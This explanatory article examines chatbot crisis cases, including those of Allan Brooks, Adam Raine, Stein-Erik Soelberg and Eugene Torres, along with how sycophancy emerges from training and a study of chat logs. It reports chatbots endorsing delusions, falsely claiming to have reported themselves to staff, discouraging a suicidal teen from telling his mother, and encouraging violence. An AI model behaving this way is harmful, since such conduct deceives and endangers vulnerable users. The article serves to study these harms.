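# What Chatbot Crisis Cases Show About AI's Power to Persuade and Manipulate People

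## The cases and the question they raise

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which companies train on enormous quantities of text. Since 2023, and in large numbers since 2025, people have come to believe things their families could not make sense of after weeks or months of talking with chatbots, such as that the software was conscious, that it channelled spirits, or that government agents were after them. Some broke with relatives or lost their jobs. Some harmed themselves or other people, and some died. A crisis case is a documented episode in which a person suffered delusions, self-harm, violence or a breakdown in daily life during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused any of it.

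Companies build chatbots to answer questions, keep people company and sell subscriptions. None appears to have wanted its chatbot to lead users to cut ties with their families or risk their lives. If a chatbot can do this to some users without being built to deceive, what should we expect of an AI system that was built to influence people, or has learned to? Whether the cases suggest that such a system would do much more harm depends on what happened in them, and people who have looked at them closely disagree about that.

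### From first reports to lawsuits

- 2023: A Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot about climate change. British prosecutors argued that a companion chatbot had emboldened a man who entered Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. In November the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis.
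- 2024: A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company that offers role-playing chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son.
- 2025: OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered and agreed with users too much. Newspapers reported one delusional episode after another, a support group called the Human Line Project started up for people who had been through them, and families began to sue OpenAI.
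- 2026: Researchers caught up. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the conversations of 19 users. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and classified 28 as having psychosis linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits against the company, by the count in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

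A complaint sets out what plaintiffs allege, and courts have yet to test most of these allegations.

### Why chatbots agree with people

Developers make a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, a model learns to predict text. In much of that text, people flatter, plead and deceive, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that models seem to pick up persuasive and manipulative ways of writing from it. In the second stage, developers train the model on human approval. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and developers adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

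People like to hear that they are right, and training a chatbot on human ratings can magnify even a slight preference for flattery. As an invented example, suppose raters who see a frank reply and a flattering one, otherwise equally good, pick the flattering one 55% of the time. The usual formula puts the probability of picking reply A over reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward score, so the flattering reply scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher. The developers then train the chatbot to maximise the score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of a flattering reply equal the original odds times e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4, and a chatbot that began by flattering half the time now does it 88% of the time.

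The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user whether or not that is warranted. Carroll and colleagues say an incentive exists for a behaviour whenever that behaviour raises the reward during training. They reserve the word "intent" for systems that can be understood as planning how their behaviour will affect some objective. Sycophancy needs only the incentive, so it can arise without anyone wanting it. Carroll and colleagues add that a longer horizon gives more room for manipulation, since no system can addict a user in a single step. A chatbot scored one reply at a time therefore has less incentive to manipulate someone over months than one scored on how long the user stays.

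### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 participants, uses the word in this broad sense and distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. Coercion is different because it restricts the person's options, typically by threat, and can leave their reasoning intact.

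Someone who wants a woman to stop speaking to her brother could try to influence her in several ways. Showing her real bank records that prove he stole from her is rational persuasion. Exploiting her fear of betrayal after she has gone three nights without sleep is manipulation. Showing her forged bank records is deception, and threatening to publish her private messages unless she drops him is coercion.

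Some sources divide these categories differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), on AI agents that influence one another, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as three separate processes. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and holds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) rightly stresses that manipulation is often covert, but concealment is a poor way to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, though both are hard to miss. The same entry finds that a strict "bypassing reason" test excludes too much, because the targets of most everyday manipulation still reason, but do it badly. The definition includes "weakening" to cover these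 cases.

Flattery from a chatbot is hard to classify as manipulation. The user can see the compliments, though perhaps not the training that produced them. Akbulut and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it deliberately subverts someone's reasoning, which is hard to establish for a program that has learned to agree with users. But praise can reinforce a false belief without being intended to, so it is safer to ask first what effect the conversations had and to treat intent as a separate question.

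### Delusion, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, adds in its glossary that the belief is false and that other members of the person's culture do not ordinarily accept it. The entry on delusions in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports objections to both additions. A belief formed and defended just like a delusion might happen to be true, and the culture clause rules out group delusions by definition.

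Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist whom the National Academy of Medicine interviewed for *What is AI Psychosis?*, says conviction in a belief runs from 1 to 100%, and only the top of that range counts as a delusion. Clinicians in his field use a scale from 0 to 6, on which 1 or 2 is ordinary, 3 to 5 is a problem, and 6 is fully delusional. Girgis also says that a person who reaches full conviction stays vulnerable to relapse for life. The US National Institute of Mental Health is more hopeful, noting in *Understanding Psychosis* that some people who get early treatment never have another episode.

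Psychosis is a broader term than delusion. It means a loss of contact with reality, and its symptoms also include hallucinations and disorganised speech or behaviour. "AI psychosis" is a media label that no diagnostic manual lists. The mailing-list post *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* quotes a Wired article in which James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, called the label a misnomer. MacCabe would prefer "AI delusional disorder", and other psychiatrists have complained that the popular name ignores every symptom except delusions. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the label implies a cause nobody has shown, and suggests "AI-associated psychosis" instead.

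The label also covers quite different events. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Harvard psychiatrist John Torous explains how he and two co-authors sort them by the part the chatbot played. The chatbot may be a catalyst of symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, or an amplifier of symptoms in someone who has one. It may be a co-author, where a story that develops between user and chatbot encourages risky action. Or it may only be the object of the delusion, as the television has been for other patients.

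### Persuasive power or vulnerable users

Those who see real persuasive power in the cases can point out that a chatbot, unlike a television, talks back. Torous makes this observation, and a chatbot can keep talking back for thousands of messages. Some of the people who spiralled had no known psychiatric history. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a patient with new-onset psychosis whose chat logs show the chatbot validating and encouraging her delusions. More than 60% of the Human Line Project's members had no history of mental illness. The product seems to have mattered too, since 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, although far more people were also using chatbots by then. All this happened without the chatbots having a goal, a plan or a chosen target, so, the argument goes, a chatbot designed to persuade should have more effect.

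The opposing view starts from how common psychosis is. NIMH cites estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop it each year. If 100 million chatbot users develop psychosis at the same rate, there will be 15,000 to 100,000 new cases among them each year even if chatbots have no effect. Many of those people will be talking to a chatbot as they fall ill, and their messages will sound delusional because they are becoming delusional. Heavy use may itself be a symptom. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. Families tend to blame the chatbot for social withdrawal and lost sleep, which NIMH lists as early warning signs of psychosis.

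The way cases are selected also limits what they can show. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came from a survey of users who believed a chatbot had harmed them and from the Human Line Project, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. Researchers can use such a sample to describe spirals, but not to estimate how often conversations turn into them. Torous, who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Psychiatric News reported that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the cases at Vanderbilt and had rarely set off new ones. The same search found another 28 patients with delusions about AI but no evidence that they had used it.

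This is a strong argument against using the news reports to measure how chatbots affect an average user, but a weaker argument that chatbots have no effect. Sarma allows that a chatbot might worsen an episode, or bring it on sooner, in someone who would have had one anyway, and either could be disastrous for that person. A chatbot can influence someone who is already vulnerable, so sorting users into the ill and the healthy will not settle whether chatbots contribute to harm.

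### Four questions to ask of a case

A crisis case counts as evidence of persuasive power only once four questions about it have been answered. The most basic is what changed. The user may have formed a new belief, become more convinced of an old one, or acted on it. These are different effects, and a user who types a wild claim into a chat window may not have experienced any of them. Girgis's scale helps here because moves from 20 to 30% conviction and from 99 to 100% are both "reinforcement" but have very different consequences.

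We also need to know what the person believed before talking to the chatbot. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, so identifying it requires knowing their initial inclination. Someone who arrives 60% sure of a conspiracy and leaves certain has undergone belief strengthening. Belief creation would mean adopting an idea they neither held nor leaned towards before. Even plaintiffs sometimes allege only strengthening. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, one suit alleges that ChatGPT drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into delusions he had brought to it.

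The before-and-after difference is still not the chatbot's effect, because people also change without chatbots. The right comparison is the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues make this point about AI systems in general. Using a person's initial state as the baseline attributes every later change to the system, so researchers try to estimate the "natural shifts" that would have occurred without it. Torous gives a clinical example, that a person who is developing schizophrenia and fixates on a chatbot will probably go on developing schizophrenia if somebody takes the chatbot away. There is also more than one sensible comparison. Before chatbots, patients at Girgis's clinic found their unusual ideas confirmed in online articles and videos, so "no chatbot" may in practice mean turning to those instead.

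The last question is who chose the direction in which the person moved. Akbulut and colleagues told their model which side to argue, then measured how far participants shifted compared with people who had only read information cards. In a crisis case, nobody assigns the chatbot a side. If the user supplies the belief and the chatbot keeps agreeing, the user is setting the direction, however quickly the belief grows. Moving a person toward something they did not want is a different ability, and it is the one a system with its own aims would need. For this question, at least, evidence is often available, because a complete chat log shows who raised an idea first.

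## Reading the record of a single case

Few people outside the AI companies see a complete chat log. Readers usually get an account that somebody put together for a purpose, such as winning a lawsuit or warning other users, and that purpose affects what the account includes. So it helps to know what kind of record the answers would be based on before asking the four questions about a case.

| Kind of record | Who chooses what goes in | What it is good for |
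|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Nobody, if it is complete | Who raised an idea first, how often the chatbot agreed, how it responded to doubt |
| Excerpts in a complaint | Lawyers who want to show that the chatbot did harm | That the chatbot wrote certain words, though not how typical they were |
| Company's court filing | Lawyers who want to show that it did not | Facts the complaint left out, with the same caution |
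| Press interview | A journalist, who may have seen some or all of the chats | The order of events, and whatever relatives or colleagues confirm |
| User's recollection | The user, looking back | What the episode felt like and, less reliably, what the user believed before it |

A full transcript is by far the best of these, but it contains only what the two sides typed, so sleep, drugs and phone calls appear only if the user mentions them. Many articles about a case retell a single newspaper story, so a large number of articles doesn't mean the case is well documented. Even doctors' summaries can rely on journalism. For example, Jutla, Onwuzulike, Girgis and colleagues cite press reports for the case of Alex Taylor, a Florida man with schizophrenia who died after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

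### Allan Brooks

Of four widely reported cases, Allan Brooks's has the fullest record. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a long Toronto Life magazine article, follows his chats almost day by day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the conversation, which ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). Brooks's lawyers reproduce dated screenshots in the *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

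Brooks was a single father of three in his late forties who recruited workers for construction companies in Ontario. He had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for emails, recipes and talking through the end of his marriage. He had dropped out of high school and had long felt capable of more. He told Michigan Public (2026), a radio network, that he had no history of mental health problems.

On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT what mathematicians are really finding when they calculate more of its digits. He remarked that ordinary mathematics seemed like a 2D approach to a 4D world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. He wondered whether numbers might change over time. Thirty-six messages after his first question about pi, ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil". When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered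 "Not even remotely crazy" and suggested that he write a manifesto.

Over the next few days ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", told him it was worth patenting and, when he asked what else it could be applied to, suggested cryptography. It soon claimed that the two of them had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and that he must warn the authorities. On May 15 he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. Two days later ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began peeking through his curtains before going outside. He was spending more than ten hours a day in the chat, was barely eating and had used up a week of vacation.

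Brooks had doubts throughout. His lawyers count more than 50 requests for a reality check. On May 13, for example, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation, and it replied that it was not role-playing and that he was not hallucinating. He also looked for opinions outside the chat. Four old friends who saw screenshots were enthusiastic, but his brother told him to snap out of it.

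A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, ended the episode, but only when Brooks consulted it again. When he first described the theory to it, mid-episode, Gemini answered that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. On May 24, having realised that his earlier prompts were leading, he opened a new chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini said the chance that it was real was "approaching 0%". ChatGPT defended the theory, and Brooks spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other until he could no longer believe the theory. Gemini's answer probably changed mostly because Brooks had used neutral wording and a new chat, since the model itself was no more sceptical than it had been the week before.

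Milton's article also shows what a plaintiff's excerpts can leave out. When Brooks's lawyers describe how he broke free, they skip Gemini's flattering answer and go straight to its sceptical one. They also cut off his message to ChatGPT about his brother with an ellipsis after the word "mania". Milton quotes the rest, which ends, "So I'm downplaying it to him now." ChatGPT replied that he didn't need his brother to believe him. That was terrible advice for a man who was hardly sleeping, but Brooks had already begun hiding things from his brother, and ChatGPT endorsed it. A reader of the complaint could easily think it was ChatGPT's idea.

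The chatbot's confession is weaker evidence than either account. After Brooks turned against it, ChatGPT apologised at length, listed the harm it had done and told him it had reported itself to staff at OpenAI. Adler knew that it had no way to do this, and OpenAI confirmed as much. Brooks's lawyers treat the list of harms as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his condition. More likely, ChatGPT produced the list because it agreed with Brooks as readily when he was angry as it had when he was elated.

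Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools over one conversation of more than 200 messages. By Milton's account, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. These figures cover a small part of the chats, and software produced them. But nobody could have calculated them from a complaint, because its writer has no reason to include the dull messages.

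We can say with some confidence that Brooks acquired a new belief and acted on it, to his real detriment. How firmly he held it is less clear, since he kept it despite his brother's alarm but gave it up in under an hour in response to Gemini's arguments, which would not happen with a delusion in the strict sense. The published chats contain no trace of the theory before May 6, though he came to them already feeling that he was destined for something greater. Both sides steered the conversation, Brooks by supplying the idea of changing numbers and ChatGPT by supplying the broken encryption, the duty to warn and the surveillance. The one question no log can answer is how Brooks would have spent that May without ChatGPT. OpenAI told Milton that the case was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation", and as of March 2026 it had not filed a defence.

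### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT chats afterwards and sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC quote the chats at length in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), and OpenAI has answered in court, so the public has two competing selections from the same log.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and anxiety and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog, and in December he wrote that the thought of suicide could be calming. His parents' lawyers say that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day with ChatGPT and had told it that nobody else knew of his suicide attempts. The lawyers themselves quote a message from shortly before he died, in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.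 They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods. They also say it repeatedly suggested that he reach out for help, though they call some of these suggestions perfunctory.

The lawyers allege that Adam came to believe he had a genuine emotional bond with ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT used its place in his life to keep him from confiding in his family. He did not come to believe a false theory, as Brooks did. The allegation about his family matters a great deal for judging influence, so its wording deserves attention.

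The quoted messages are from March 27, two weeks before Adam's death. He had described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT replied that for now it was "okay—and honestly wise—to avoid opening up to your mom". A few minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions in his room so that somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. The lawyers omit some text at this point, marking the gap with an ellipsis, and the quotation continues: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." ChatGPT then offered either to help him work out whom he could safely talk to in real life or to keep the matter "just here, just us".

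On their face, these words discourage a boy from telling his mother, minutes before he says he wants to be stopped. Some context softens them a little. Three days earlier, he had told ChatGPT that he tried to get his mother to notice something was wrong and she said nothing, so the advice to stay quiet partly echoed his own disappointment. ChatGPT also limited the advice to "for now" and left open talking to someone else. But he had just disclosed another suicide attempt, and a sensible adult in ChatGPT's place would have involved his parents at once.

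OpenAI replied in a filing of November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. It added that Adam had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), which misdates the death to 2024. OpenAI listed "misuse" of the product among the possible causes, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*.

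OpenAI also complained that the family's lawyers had used "selective portions" of the chats. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the company's response disturbing and accused it of finding fault with everyone else.

Both sides may be right about the chats. A chatbot could point a boy towards help a hundred times and still advise him to say nothing on the day he was thinking of telling his mother, and that advice might matter more than all the rest. Totals can mislead in the family's favour too. Their lawyers note that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but a chatbot writes far longer messages than a teenager, and many of its mentions may have come in messages that urged him to get help.

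The exchange of March 27 is better evidence of who set the direction than most of what is public about Brooks. Adam proposed to let himself be found, and ChatGPT argued against it. A sycophantic chatbot would have been expected to agree. So at least once, unless the missing words change the meaning, the chatbot opposed something that a vulnerable user had just said he wanted. Separating someone from the people who could help is a known way that people control others, but these lines can't show that ChatGPT had that aim.

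Both sides' filings contain evidence that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. It is harder to tell from excerpts whether the chats turned those thoughts into plans, though the sealed transcripts could at least show the order of events. They can't show whether he would have told his mother if ChatGPT had encouraged him to, or whether telling her would have saved him.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

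On August 5, 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found 83-year-old Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, dead in the home they shared. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had posted many of his chatbot conversations on Instagram and YouTube. This record is unusual because the user chose the excerpts himself, before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit.

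Soelberg was 56 and had worked in the technology industry until 2021. He had moved in with his mother in 2018, the year of his divorce. Police reports from late 2018 on describe alcoholism and suicide threats and attempts. In October 2024 he began posting videos comparing chatbots. He came to call ChatGPT "Bobby", regard it as his best friend and expect to reunite with it in the afterlife.

In the posted chats, Soelberg usually brought a suspicion and ChatGPT backed it. He thought the new packaging on a bottle of vodka meant someone was trying to poison him, and ChatGPT agreed that it fitted a covert attempt to kill him. He said his mother had tried to drug him through the air vents of his car, and ChatGPT accepted this. When he asked it to scan a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, it found symbols that it linked to his mother and to a demon. It also told him that his risk of being delusional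 was near zero, and it prompted him to test whether his mother was a spy.

By that summer Soelberg believed that his mother was spying on him and trying to poison him, and he killed her. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking and built a universe out of it. Even the plaintiff's metaphor implies that the delusional ideas began with Soelberg.

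That is most of what the record shows about who introduced which idea. Soelberg raised the poisoning, while ChatGPT appears to have introduced the demon in the receipt and the idea of testing his mother. It is much harder to establish how his beliefs changed. Police reports show that he had been in trouble for years, but not when he first suspected his mother, and if he was already certain, ChatGPT could have done little to make him more so. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist, found common psychotic themes of paranoia and persecution in the chats, but these would also be expected if Soelberg had been falling ill regardless of the software. Public posts are a poor guide to the step that matters most here, from believing his mother was an enemy to killing her, because people post what they want others to see. It is therefore even harder than in the other cases to know what would have happened without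 ChatGPT. It is reasonable to think that ChatGPT was dangerous for him, as a friend who agreed that his mother was poisoning him would have been, but the posts don't show how much difference it made.

### Eugene Torres

Eugene Torres's case has the least public evidence, although his story was widely retold. Most accounts derive from one New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, published on June 13, 2025, which combined Torres's recollections with quotations from his chats.

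Torres was a 42-year-old accountant who had used ChatGPT for routine office work, according to the summary in eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*. Then he began asking it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion that someone else controls. ChatGPT told him he was "one of the Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake them from within. It suggested that he abandon his friends and family and change his medication. Tom's Hardware reports that it also encouraged him to take high doses of ketamine, an anaesthetic also used recreationally, and told him he could fly.

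Torres survived and told Hill that he had come to believe he was living in a false world, taken more ketamine and cut himself off from the people close to him. He also says that ChatGPT at one point displayed a message advising him to get mental help, and that the message then disappeared. If so, a safeguard may have started to work and then failed, but checking that would require OpenAI's logs.

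The blogger John Gruber (2025) objected to Hill's article on the day it came out. He accepted that ChatGPT's answers had fed Torres's paranoia and delusions, but saw "zero evidence" that they had caused them. Gruber noted that Torres was already taking medication and had brought up the simulation himself. The objection has merit, because an interview after the event can't separate the chatbot's effect from whatever was already happening to Torres. But thousands of healthy people bring up simulation theory, and the fact that Torres did so doesn't explain the Breakers, the ketamine or the break with his family, which ChatGPT recommended, according to the quoted messages.

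The record partly answers only one of the four questions, the one about direction. Torres chose the topic, and ChatGPT proposed several of the most harmful steps. We have only his memory as evidence of what he believed before and how far he changed. His use of medication doesn't show whether he was near a breakdown, and we can only guess what would have happened without ChatGPT. Retellings don't settle these questions, and they have added errors. Tom's Hardware says the episode lasted months, while other outlets give a different length.

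### The lawsuits of 2026

The number of lawsuits has grown faster than the evidence outsiders can examine. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) opens with a message that ChatGPT allegedly sent Lines on the day he attempted suicide, telling him that he had made his choice and that this was his moment to let go. Such a message would bear directly on what he did. But his lawyers chose to put it first, and to judge its influence a reader would need to know what Lines had just written and whether he had already decided.

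*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes a lawsuit that a woman filed anonymously in April over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, and that he used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, which he then spread among her friends, family, colleagues and clients. The evidence of what he did may be unusually good, because such reports leave a trail outside the chat and the people who received them can testify. His beliefs before he turned to ChatGPT are harder to establish, since his ex-girlfriend may remember signs of them but was not present when he used it.

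California courts have had to work through a lot of procedure before they can weigh any of this, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) made no findings about what ChatGPT did to anyone. In the order, issued on February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits from around the state, including those by Brooks, the Raines and First County Bank, so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause, neither side could bring motions over evidence or press challenges to the complaints.

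Some of the other lawsuits may never reach the question of whether a chatbot influenced someone. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge could accept that argument without deciding whether the chats affected him. On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta. Claims about how a company treats its users in general can succeed without anyone establishing what happened to a particular person.

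The Raine transcripts may be more informative than any verdict because they would show how often ChatGPT urged Adam to talk to his family, how often it advised against it, and what he did each time.

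## What collections of chat logs show about how users were influenced

The Raine transcripts are under seal, but researchers have obtained long chat logs from a small number of other users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore of Stanford University and 13 co-authors, covers 391,562 messages that 19 users exchanged with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Nine of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, as Allan Brooks did, nine discussed with the chatbot whether it was sentient, and one died by suicide.

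Because the researchers selected users who reported harm, the rates below describe spirals and not chatbot use in general.

### How a language model sorted the messages

The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user voicing suicidal thoughts. There were too many messages for people to read closely, so a language model read each one along with the three before it and scored, from 0 to 10, how clearly it fitted each code. Scores at or above a cut-off counted as a match.

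To check the model, members of the research team judged 560 messages without seeing its answers, three people to a message. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. Some of that agreement could be chance, which a measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the model's was 0.566. The people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure. Some of the codes are hard to apply, since a sentence that sounds grandiose to one reader may sound merely enthusiastic to another.

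Most of the model's mistakes were false alarms. The raters rejected 116 of the 299 messages it flagged, but it missed only 8 of the 191 messages that they thought fitted a code. The study's rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### The influence techniques in the logs

The table lists chatbot behaviours from the logs that could plausibly change what a user believes or does. Four of the 19 users account for 64% of the messages, so each percentage is an average of the users' individual rates. The last column shows how many flagged messages in the validation sample most of the human raters agreed were flagged correctly.

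| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Users who got it five or more times | Flagged messages that raters upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or affirmed the user's views | 65.0% | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it lacked | 36.7% | 19 | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 19 | 3 of 9 |
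| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 19 | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or sentience | 21.2% | 18 | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 | 11 of 12 |
| Claimed a unique bond with the user | 7.7% | 17 | 7 of 11 |
| Told the user that others admired them | 3.6% | 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Dismissed counter-evidence | 2.7% | 16 | None in sample |

The figures for sentience and romance look reliable, but the one for grand significance does not. If the raters would have upheld only 4 in every 13 flagged messages across all the logs, the true rate would be about 12%, though 13 messages are too few to rely on. Chatbots certainly made such claims, as when one told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP", but they may have done so much less often than reported.

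Some form of sycophancy appears in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in the logs. That total includes restating what the user said, which a good listener also does. But the chatbots often restated an idea in a grander form and added that the user was unique for having thought of it. The user may then believe the grander version is what they meant all along.

The 2.7% rate for dismissing counter-evidence may be low partly because a chatbot can only dismiss evidence that somebody has brought up. The study doesn't report how often chatbots dismissed doubts when users raised them, which would be a more useful number. In one log, a user brought up articles and the opinions of people they knew. The chatbot rejected them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

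A chatbot's false claims about its abilities can do harm in a less obvious way, by making a conversation seem to have effects in the outside world. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) gives an example from Brooks's log. When Brooks doubted that ChatGPT had really reported itself to OpenAI, the chatbot told him that his distress automatically triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag".

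The logs contain no evidence that a chatbot used these techniques deliberately. In *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Moore puts more blame on the way developers design the models to please and defer to users than on any "evil AI".

The study's biggest gap is its lack of a comparison group. We don't know how often the same chatbots praised users who came to no harm. If they also affirmed people who wanted help with a spreadsheet 65% of the time, affirmation alone can't explain why these 19 users spiralled. It might still matter, because praising a plan to warn the security services is more harmful than praising a spreadsheet. To find out which behaviours set the harmful conversations apart, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well.

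### Romance and longer conversations

After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience and of grand significance also went with longer conversations. It's tempting to conclude that romance keeps people talking, and it may, but the calculation can't show it. For each kind of message, the researchers fitted the equation

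log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message is romantic, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (position in the conversation) + error

and e^β₁ gives the ratio of more than two. Position here means the fraction of the conversation already completed. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 left to come, and one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. Once position is fixed, then, the only thing left to vary is the total length of the conversation. So the result amounts to saying that romantic messages turn up in long conversations, which would also be true if people simply took a long time to get round to romance.

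Lonely or infatuated users might also write more romantic messages and stay longer regardless of what the chatbot replied. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the chatbot decline romance with a random half of users and comparing how long each half kept talking.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience, as it was across all the logs. Those logs include users who never raised romance, so some of the difference comes from comparing romantic conversations with unromantic ones, and only the rest comes from the chatbot responding to what the user had just written.

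### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The chatbots did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

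One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. The violent intention came from him and the chatbot accepted it. Influence in the logs usually runs in this direction, from user to chatbot. The opposite happened when Adam Raine wrote that he wanted somebody to stop him and the chatbot did not go along with that wish.

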